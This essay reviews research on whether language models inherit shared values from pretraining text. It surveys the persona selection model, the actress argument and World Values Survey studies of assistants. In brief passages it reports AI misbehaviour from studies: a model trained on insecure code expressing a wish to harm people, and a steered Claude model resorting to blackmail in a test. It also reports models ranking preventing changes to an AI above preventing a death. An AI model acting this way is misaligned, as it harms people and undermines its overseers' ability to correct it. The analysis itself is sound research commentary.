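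But it is odd to say that a mixture has values. If we sample A's base model a hundred times on the evenly spread question, about 74 answers endorse the view and 26 reject it. A person who answered this way would seem to have no settled opinion. The base model has a value prior, but it is still an open question whether anything in the model favours one answer over the other.

### Predicting people and being one

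Yudkowsky and Soares think that a model trained to predict people doesn't end up with values anything like theirs. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar without becoming drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, any adjustment that made her drunk would soon disappear, because being drunk would make her confuse one drinker with another. On this argument, training for prediction selects against a model having the states it predicts.

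People predict one another partly by putting themselves in a similar mental state. To guess how Alice will act when she is angry, you can let yourself feel a little angry and notice what you want to do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works only because you and Alice have the same kind of brain. A language model starts out with nothing like a human brain, so they expect training to produce some other method. They add that efficient reasoning about a complicated event usually tracks many possibilities at once and seldom looks like a detailed replay of it.

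Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). The internet probably contains lists of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Anybody can write such a list by multiplying pairs of primes, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorise it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Similarly, people make spelling mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes considerable knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that prediction is a different and harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

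Commenters mostly accepted that the task is hard but disputed the argument's last step. One pointed out that only the difference between the tasks, not their difficulty, could support a conclusion about different ways of thinking. The commenter also complained that the title describes what GPTs are, while the argument concerns only the task developers train them on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point that at the level where a model is a predictor of tokens, a human is a predictor of sense data. Humans still have values, so a predictive objective can't rule values out. It can't explain them either, because evolution also gave human brains hunger, fear and affection.

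The drunkenness example makes the objection look stronger than it is, because drunkenness is unusual in interfering with every kind of thought, which kindness doesn't do. Kindness would interfere with prediction only if the model couldn't switch it off, because the model would then expect cruel speakers to be kinder than they are. So training should weed out values that bias every prediction, but it constrains much less which answer a model gives when the context doesn't establish who is speaking.

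The objection also only partly undermines the claim about common values. Two actresses who had studied the same bar would give similar performances, and two models trained on the same text could likewise express similar values, even if neither had humanlike motives. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that agreement isn't evidence that the models share motives. In situations the training text doesn't cover, they might disagree, or agree on something nobody wanted.

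### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, accept much of the comparison with acting but draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they say that a base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from real people to science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, "the Assistant", whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. They say that others had already put these ideas forward.

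*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends can still be one persona if their values stay the same. A speaker's values help predict what they will write next, so a model that can infer those values from a few paragraphs has an advantage over one that can't. The paper also describes the Assistant as a patchwork of many speakers, which might include values that its developers never intended.

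In terms of the mixture formula, post-training changes the probabilities of the authors. Marks and colleagues discuss a version in which each training example works as evidence about who is speaking. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$,

$$p(z|x,y) \propto p(y|x,z)\, p(z|x).$$

Suppose that one author in a hundred is malicious, and that a malicious author is 50 times as likely as a well-meaning one to slip an unrequested security hole into a program. One such program raises the probability that its author is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second by the same author raises it to 96%. A similar inference may explain emergent misalignment, in which a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, so that writing it implied no malice, this effect disappeared.

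Other experiments fit the same pattern. After training on archaic names for birds, a model answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another model was trained on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had been shown no examples of Pangolin doing so. Sometimes a persona carries over when nobody wants it. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

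A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so if the model had stayed harmless after training on it, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred a careless author. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked malicious, which the critic disputed. The co-author also argued that no such explanation works for the bird names, since people who use archaic names are obviously more likely to belong to an earlier century. The critic granted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

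The dispute over the code depends on whether careless or malicious programmers would be more likely to write those particular programs, and the two sides disagreed about that. Malicious programmers are rare, but that doesn't settle the question, because thousands of training examples can outweigh almost any starting odds. The critic is right more generally that predictions researchers publish before an experiment would be worth more than explanations they find afterwards.

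### Personas inside the model

Further evidence comes from models' internal activity, in which researchers can identify patterns, or features, that become active when a particular concept is present. Marks and colleagues describe a feature in GPT-4o that strengthens when the model becomes misaligned and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Researchers can increase or decrease the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening this feature. Another group found a direction in models' activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

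Such patterns form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits were present after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining and still largely worked for steering the model after post-training. The paper covers only four traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that researchers can read emotion from a base model's activity as accurately as from an instruction-tuned model's, and treats this as evidence for the persona selection model.

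These results establish that pretraining supplies the materials that post-training uses to build an assistant. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because the actress in their analogy also needs some representation of drunkenness to predict drunks. The steering experiments go further, since they connect a representation of other people's traits to the assistant's own behavior. But an actress who uses her knowledge of villains to play one would show the same connection.

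Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether anything apart from the Assistant has goals, and they don't claim to have ruled out that something does. At one end, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between personas to keep users engaged, so that the system as a whole pursues engagement even though none of the personas cares about it.

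One of their tests bears on where preferences come from. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides whether the model will get a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose or one that it tends to avoid, and ended it just before the result. Claude had to complete the user's sentence, not reply to it. In one case, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails a plan to poison a city's water, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A similar bias appeared across 50 versions of the message. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

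The preference had evidently spread beyond the Assistant's lines, which is awkward for the strictest operating-system view. Marks and colleagues note that the shoggoth view can explain it as a preference of the model itself, while the operating-system view can explain it as a leak from the Assistant into other characters. The base model's even split suggests that pretraining alone did not create a general pull towards pleasant outcomes. Pretraining may still be the source of the preference, because it could have supplied a character who would hate to poison a city without letting that character's preference affect the coin toss.

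If the persona selection model is broadly right, training on overlapping text should give different companies' models mostly the same characters, even where the proportions differ. In the worked example, both corpora include authors who endorse the view and authors who reject it. A's base model gives 0.84 and B's gives 0.27, but either developer could train its model towards either kind of author. Whether the finished assistants agree would then depend heavily on which characters the developers choose and how far training can move a model from its starting odds.

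### Norms in ordinary language

The Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* puts less weight on characters and more on language itself. A promise binds the speaker, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse admits there was a standard and asks for an exception. Predicting a conversation well requires learning these relations. A model learns very little from one Reddit post saying "taxes are dumb", but from millions of such judgments it learns what people complain about and how others respond. The essay therefore predicts that a model trained on human text will start out partly aligned with human norms, and that post-training will select from what is already there.

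This argument works best for norms that nearly everyone takes for granted. Writers on both sides of a dispute about taxes expect people to keep promises and to give reasons for an accusation, so models trained on quite different text should all learn these expectations. The argument gives much less reason to expect the models to agree about taxes.

The essay considers the objection that being able to play a saint doesn't make an actor one. It answers that a model trained on the full range of human judgments has internalised the structure that makes post-training work. That answer is too weak to support the essay's conclusion, because it explains why a model would be easy to teach but not whether it has any leaning before post-training. Elsewhere the essay suggests more strongly that a system whose skill consists in applying norms may be unable to be indifferent to them. But a good con artist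 understands promises very well and uses that understanding to cheat people.

Human text also contains human vices, as the essay acknowledges. It cites work in which Anthropic researchers strengthened a representation of desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model resorted to blackmail more often in a test. The researchers traced such representations largely to pretraining. If different models inherit values from the same writing, they may also share a tendency to cut corners under pressure.

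### Observations that would favour each side

The Cosmos Institute names two findings that would count against its view. The first is that base models' human-like behaviour does not change with the framing of the prompt. This test is too easy to pass, because any competent predictor, including Yudkowsky's actress, has to respond to framing. The second is that post-training aligns a system that has learned from no human-made data as easily as it aligns a language model. This result would be damaging, but the comparison is hard to carry out because the feedback in post-training normally comes from humans or from models that learned from them.

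A better test would be to train models on corpora that express different values, as already suggested, while holding the models' knowledge constant. Every corpus would cover the same moral views in different proportions, and researchers would check that the models could all imitate every view equally well. If the models' unprompted choices still followed the proportions in their corpora, both in questionnaires and in unfamiliar tasks, learning to predict text would have passed on more than knowledge. If the differences vanished whenever a task no longer resembled the training text, there would be a stronger case that the models were only performing the values.

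Narrow training offers another test. The persona view predicts that a model's behaviour will spread along the lines of human character, so that training in one kind of dishonesty encourages others that tend to go with it in people. Side effects that regularly followed no pattern found in people or fictional characters would count against the view. At present, though, its supporters can explain odd behaviour as a failure of portrayal. Marks and colleagues attribute bizarre errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model that is trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the skill. They say something similar about the strings of gibberish that can make a model comply with harmful requests. Both explanations are plausible, but unless supporters say beforehand which failures they would not explain this way, almost no result could count against the view. Marks and colleagues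 themselves list the precise meaning of "persona", and the kinds of learning that their model rules out, among the open questions.

Much may depend on how models change as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A commenter on LessWrong expects this to distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the pretraining text. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if the persona selection model is right, we should expect trouble, because the text has no examples of real superintelligent systems from which to extrapolate. Marks and colleagues say their persona selection model did not seem to become a weaker guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they call this an intuitive impression. Measuring how several companies' models change as reinforcement learning increases would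 be more informative. If the models kept recognisably human traits and went on agreeing in unfamiliar situations, that would be evidence for inherited personas. Coherent goals that fit no human or fictional character would instead support Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

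## Do models from different developers express the same values?

If overlapping training text gives models common values, assistants from different companies should give similar answers to questions about what matters. Several groups have tested this, and their results vary widely, partly because they measure values in different ways.

### Three instruments

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a questionnaire that social scientists have given to people in about a hundred countries since 1981. Respondents say, for instance, whether they agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Researchers often use the answers to place countries on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of minorities and concern for civil rights and the environment. The vertical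 axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion and family, to secular values, which are associated with support for abortion and euthanasia. Italy lies near the middle of the map, Protestant European countries to the right, and most Muslim countries at the lower left.

The survey's advantage is that it compares models with real people, but the map reduces each model's many answers to two numbers. A tolerant model that avoids politics could land on the same spot as an intolerant one that favours signing petitions, if tolerance and signing petitions count equally towards self-expression. Models that are close together on the map may therefore have given different answers, although models that are far apart must have differed on at least one question.

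The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values offers more detail. It divides human values into ten kinds and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and novelty) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success through competence), power (status and control) |
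| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint that avoids upsetting others), tradition (respect for custom and religion) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (tolerance and protection of all people and nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Ten scores can show differences that a two-axis map would miss. However, Schwartz's categories describe human motives, and a model might have leanings that fit none of them.

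The third instrument, the paired choices that Mazeika and colleagues gave their models, does without a questionnaire. The researchers told each model to reply with only "A" or "B" and asked about each pair in both orders, because models can favour an option for its position. To turn thousands of choices into scores, they assumed that the utility of each outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is then

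$$\Phi(z), \qquad\text{with}\qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 that lies below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. The researchers then fitted the averages and variances to the choices.

This method works for any outcome that fits in a sentence, including ones that no survey covers, such as AI systems gaining the right to own property. The scores are meaningful only if a model's choices are consistent, and in the largest models they mostly were. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. But a forced choice produces an answer even when a model has almost no preference, and the scores include no human baseline unless researchers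 collect one separately.

None of these instruments measures what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues came a little closer by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The scores therefore carry over from multiple choice to free text, though the free-text answers still only show what a model says it would do.

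### The Economist's test of 25 models

In June 2026 The Economist put WVS questions, in English, to 25 American, Chinese and European models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, all but one fell in the self-expression half of the map. The exception, Talkie, was trained on text published before 1931, but was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were further towards self-expression than Sweden, the country furthest in that direction. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* instead reports that "several" models passed Sweden. It adds that OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that models were often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed.

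On this coarse scale, the models clearly lean the same way relative to most people, even though competing companies built them under very different governments. The two models that score beyond Sweden come from the United States and China.

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, who commented on the same chart, found the models surprisingly far apart. GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were nearly identical, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the secular axis. Il Post also singles out a DeepSeek model, V3.2, as conservative on abortion, gay marriage and American gun control, while other Chinese models mostly gave progressive answers on these subjects. R1 presumably shares more training text with other DeepSeek models than with GPT-4o. If so, the amount of shared text can't be all that determines a model's position.

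The sharpest disagreements were over current political disputes. Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the most conservative model in the test and the only one to deny that tighter gun control would make America safer. It also strongly rejected the suggestion that Musk had behaved like a Nazi, while the other models showed some sympathy for it. DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok declined to call Taiwan an independent state. A developer or its government has an obvious interest in the answers to some of these questions, so those questions are poor tests of the influence of shared text.

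The format of the question also affects the results. Il Post reports that when the Washington Post asked chatbots about American politics, ChatGPT gave arguments associated with the Democrats on every question but one. Google's models gave balanced answers more than 90% of the time, even though one of those models is among the most extreme on The Economist's map. Grok gave more left-wing answers (40%) than right-wing ones (33%).

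Il Post then asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek its own question, about the links between Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and post-fascism. All of them summarised the debate without taking a side. When the journalists followed up by asking whether Meloni should disown her party's past, only Mistral's model gave a firm yes. The neutral answers to the first question may show only that the five companies have trained their models to be cautious. A survey question with fixed answers makes it harder for a model to stay neutral, so it reveals leanings that would not show in ordinary conversation.

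### One tight core?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* uses the same survey on a far larger scale. The researchers took 242 questions from the 2017–2022 wave and set each in 625 invented situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and rank in a hierarchy. Each of the 106 models received about 150,000 queries. The researchers also scored about 95,000 human respondents on the same questions.

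The paper used a majority vote of five language models to decide which of Schwartz's ten values each survey question measures. A person's score on a value is the average of their answers to all the questions assigned to it, scaled from 0 to 1. One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the assignments. All five models assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to you, looks like the obvious choice. The paper treats a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, which is unsafe if models share their mistakes. At least four of the five models that voted are also among the models being tested.

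The researchers conclude that advanced models "crystallise" into a narrow, idealised core of values outside the range of human societies. Part of their evidence is a measure of distance that treats each country and each model as a cloud of points. For two clouds with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the squared Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

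The first term measures how far apart the centres of the clouds are, and the second measures how much their spreads differ. The largest distance between any two countries is 0.484, and most models are further than that from even the country most similar to them. Differences between the centres account for about 92% of the squared distance.

The researchers also report that 11 of 21 representative models vary less than any national group. But the variation within a country comes from different people, while the variation within a model comes from one model answering in different imagined situations. One person who answered the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a nation. The result is a good reason not to use a model as a stand-in for a population, but it doesn't show whether one model resembles another.

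For that, the most useful evidence is a table of representative models, of which these are a selection. The last column gives the closest of five types into which the researchers sorted the human respondents:

| Model | Distance from human average | Leading values | Closest human type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence | Conventional Authority |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | Dynamic Challenger |
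| Kimi K2 | 0.945 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | Dynamic Challenger |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | Stimulation, self-direction, achievement | Dynamic Challenger |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.890 | Achievement, self-direction, universalism | Quiet Conformist |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.764 | Self-direction, stimulation, achievement | Quiet Conformist |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity | Dynamic Challenger |
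| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | Universalism, stimulation, self-direction | Conventional Authority |

These figures set a minimum distance between any two models. For models $A$ and $B$ and the human average $h$,

$$d(A,B) \ge |d(A,h)-d(B,h)|,$$

so Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 are at least $1.505-0.536=0.969$ apart, whatever directions they lie in. The table uses the plain distance between averages, whereas the figure for countries is a Wasserstein distance. But the Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the distance between the averages, because its second term is never negative. If both calculations use the same ten scores, as the paper's definitions imply, these two models are at least twice as far apart as the two most different countries.

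The paper describes closed models, which companies offer only as a service, as the most tightly packed group, but their distances from the human average span 0.969, compared with 0.736 for the open models in the table. The closed models' answers also vary more across situations, with an average dispersion of 0.186 against 0.110. (The paper gives 0.159 for closed models, apparently leaving out Claude Opus 4.6.) Models appear as compact clusters in the paper's plots, but the plotting technique, UMAP, reduces ten dimensions to two. It keeps near neighbours together well but is much less reliable for judging the distances between separate groups.

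The supposed core consists largely of OpenAI models with similar values. Ten of the table's 22 models are closest to the Dynamic Challenger, a human type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of people. Six of those ten are from OpenAI. All six have stimulation as their leading value, and their distances from the human average range from 0.95 to 1.14.

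Some differences between developers may be fairly durable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the only models in the table with conformity among their top three values. *The culture clash with AI bots*, an interview published by Smith School of Business, describes a separate study of chatbots as they were in February 2025. In that study, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek were more concerned with following rules, while other chatbots leaned towards self-direction. The table's later results fit this pattern for Claude but not for DeepSeek, whose second-highest value is self-direction.

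How researchers score the survey also affects which people the models seem to resemble. Dynamic Challengers are most common in South America and Eastern Europe, but on The Economist's map, no model reflects the values of Latin America. Both projects used the WVS, so the disagreement probably comes from how they combined the answers, though they also tested different models.

### What explains the differences

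*Do LLMs Have Values?* also sets out a regression to separate the influences on a model's score for each value $d$:

$$v^{(d)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 F + \epsilon.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is 0 for a base model and 1 for an instruction-tuned one, $F$ is the model family, and $\epsilon$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The family term would be the most informative for the claim about common values. If it were small, the company that built a model would matter little after accounting for size and training stage.

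The paper reports no coefficients, so the relative importance of the three influences is unknown. The equation also has weaknesses. It uses estimated sizes for the closed models, and it assumes that instruction tuning affects a given value the same way in every model family, although the researchers conclude elsewhere that the direction of the effect depends on the developer's recipe.

The paper gives distances from the human average for many individual Qwen and Llama models, measured in the two-dimensional projection. Model size has no consistent effect on these distances. Among the Qwen2.5 base models, the distance grows from 3.0 at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.4 at 14 billion, but in the previous generation of Qwen base models, the 14-billion model is less than half as far away as the 7-billion one. Instruction tuning also does not reliably bring models closer to the human average. In 24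 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version was closer in 11 and further away in 13.

### Do preferences grow more alike with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues found convergence among more knowledgeable models on two measures. The first is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and around 0 when they are unrelated. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in performance, and found that the differences shrank as performance improved.

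Measurement error could produce at least part of this trend. Weaker models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, and noise makes any two sets of scores look less alike. Suppose that a fraction $r_1$ of the variation in one model's scores is genuine, and a fraction $r_2$ in another's. If the errors are independent and the scores centred on zero, then approximately

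$$s_{\text{measured}} = s_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

If two weak models had a true similarity of 0.9 but half the variation in their measured preferences was noise, their measured similarity would be 0.45. For two strong models with the same true similarity and only 5% noise, it would be 0.86. Preferences would seem to converge as models got stronger, even though only the noise had changed. This is a serious possibility because Mazeika and colleagues found that stronger models were more decisive and had fewer cycles in their choices. The objection doesn't affect the high similarity among the strongest models, because noise could only have reduced it.

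The researchers also fitted utilities to 150 proposals for American policy, in areas such as healthcare and immigration, and compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most of the models clustered on the left. This is stronger evidence of shared values than a general ranking of outcomes, because people disagree so much about policy. However, the politicians' preferences came from a Llama model simulating them. If it exaggerated the differences between politicians, the models being compared would have looked more alike than they are.

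*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to more recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It uses thousands of forced choices from the models to rank people, companies and countries. These rankings cover a narrower range of preferences than the 500 outcomes in the earlier study, so they can't confirm that preferences in general are still converging.

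### Changing the prompt and the task

Even a single model's values can look different under different prompts. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen et al., 2024) looked for two patterns that psychologists have found in people: which values people tend to rank highest, and which ones go together. How well models matched these patterns depended on the prompt, and the match was close with "value anchoring," which tells the model to answer as a person who holds a given value. This suggests that models have learned how human values fit together, but it is weaker evidence that the default assistant has consistent values of its own.

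Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the utilities they measured stayed stable when they translated the questions, reworded them or put unrelated text in front. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They had a model make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared its choices with those it made when asked the question on its own. The model could reason at some length before choosing. They tested five models: two versions of Llama, a Qwen, a Mistral and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

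In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as better "vibes" and being more democratic. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between every pair of contexts, and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of 300 tests. For the larger Llama model, paraphrases produced significant differences in 10% of tests, and changes in the randomness of its output did so in 5%, about what chance alone would give.

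The results also differed between developers. An earlier audit had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini favoured rich Western countries, and described this as a structural feature of generative AI. On the subjective traits, however, Mistral, Qwen and Claude all leaned towards the Global South. A conclusion about models in general would have been wrong if it had been based only on GPT-4o mini.

The second experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes. The broad order hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

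Both results can be true because the outcomes differ so much in importance. If 90% of the variation in utilities is between categories, such as saving lives, receiving money and owing it, and 10% is within them, two rankings that agree perfectly on the categories but are unrelated within them would still have a correlation of about 0.9. Similarly, a high overall similarity between different companies' models may come from easy comparisons, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease against a nuclear war, and the models could still disagree on almost everything within each category.

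The least stable categories included human life and animal welfare. Qwen's rankings of the human-life outcomes correlated at 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. When the task was a school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also count self-preservation among the unstable categories, although three of the five models ordered the self-preservation outcomes identically in every context. Those outcomes mainly moved up or down relative to the rest of the list.

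Exchange rates between outcomes were less stable than rankings. Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many units of one good a model would trade for another, and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about ten American ones. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure, the ratio of two utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. This compares the highest of five values with the lowest, so it overstates the effect of a typical change of context. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of about 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when the lower utility is close to zero, which may explain why one pair in ten shifted by a factor of about 22 or more. Even so, results from a single prompt format are not enough to show that a figure like ten to one is a fixed property of a model.

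### What agreement survives

Instability within a model doesn't necessarily mean disagreement between models. If every model became more concerned about debt when writing for Reddit, each would be inconsistent, but they would all still agree. We can write the utility that model $m$ assigns to outcome $o$ in context $c$ as

$$u_{m,c}(o) = a(o) + g_c(o) + b_m(o) + h_{m,c}(o).$$

Here $a$ is common to every model and context, $g_c$ is the effect that context $c$ has on all models, $b_m$ is model $m$'s own leaning, and $h_{m,c}$ is that model's individual reaction to the context. Models agree when $a$ and $g_c$ are large compared with $b_m$ and $h_{m,c}$. Mazeika and colleagues used only the bare question, so they could not tell a shared value from a shared way of answering bare questions.

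Some of the variation with context seems to be common to all models. In the country experiment, all five models moved towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. Trhlik and colleagues found similar evidence in free writing when they scored texts from nine models for emotion and personality. The models' order on each trait changed with the context, but the typical difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Nobody has yet published an analysis that fully separates the four terms, though the 1.2 million choices that Trhlik and colleagues released would allow one for their five models.

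Universalism and benevolence look more stable than the other values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, the invented situations barely changed models' scores on these two, while scores on power, stimulation and hedonism changed most. The change in stimulation is a further problem for the idea of a fixed core, because stimulation is the top value of most of the models supposed to belong to that core.

Models' agreement on the broad order of outcomes has held up best. They rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. Most people would choose the same order, so this agreement is weak evidence that models get their values from any particular body of text. Their shared lean towards self-expression is more informative, even though they differ widely in how far they lean, because most people in the world don't share it. Models that simply reproduced average human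 opinion would not have ended up further towards self-expression than Sweden.

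## Does the agreement between models begin in pretraining?

Most assistants lean towards self-expression on the World Values Survey map. They may have picked up that lean in pretraining, but it could also come from post-training, because developers use similar methods, give annotators similar instructions, and want products that are helpful, polite and hard to misuse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, notes that developers sometimes replace human judges with existing models that have already been through preference training. If two companies use the same model as a judge, both assistants will move towards its preferences, whatever their base models were like.

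To learn whether agreement between assistants began in pretraining, researchers need answers from the base models as well as the assistants, in at least two model families. Suppose two assistants both endorse a view 90% of the time. If their base models did the same, the agreement probably began in pretraining. If one base model endorsed the view 30% of the time and the other 70%, post-training produced the agreement. If both base models endorsed it 30% of the time, they already agreed, but post-training moved them to the opposite side.

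### Separating the causes

Post-training often has three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage.

*Value Drifts* (2025) uses checkpoints to trace a model's expressed values through post-training. In its opening example, a base model is neutral on immigration and the finished assistant is more supportive. However, each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence can't isolate the effect of one stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* avoids this problem by varying the sequence. Two of its five versions contain the same stages but swap the order of preference training and reinforcement learning.

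A difference between the base model and the assistant might also come from researchers prompting them differently. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) avoids this by using identical prompts and scoring for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, but it describes the comparison as preliminary and specific to that model family.

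Even a careful comparison of checkpoints can lead to the wrong conclusion about cause. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They scored biases from −1 to 1. On one test of whether prior beliefs distort logical reasoning, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero. After each model's usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Anyone looking only at these checkpoints would conclude that the fine-tuning data caused the difference.

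Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the data, so that each base model also learned from the other's examples. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. A model's score on any bias can be written as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij},$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of base model $i$, $b_j$ is the effect of instruction data $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is any effect of the particular combination. The fine-tuned models' bias patterns grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two common datasets gave a similar result. Pretraining had apparently left tendencies that were invisible until fine-tuning brought them out.

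A regression across existing models, like the one on 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, can't test this as directly because it has only the combinations developers happened to build. But the swap also leaves open where common values come from. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, and any of these could contribute to $a_i$. The experiment also explains why models differ, while the claim about shared text is mainly about $\mu$, the part all the models have in common. All four combinations went through both pretraining and instruction tuning, so swapping the data can't show which stage produced $\mu$. Itzhak and colleagues mention a better experiment, pretraining one model on different corpora and then fine-tuning every copy identically, but they dismiss it as too expensive.

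### How similar are models' answers?

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings.

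Answers from the same model usually had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest that developers may share data pipelines or that synthetic text may have contaminated the models' training data.

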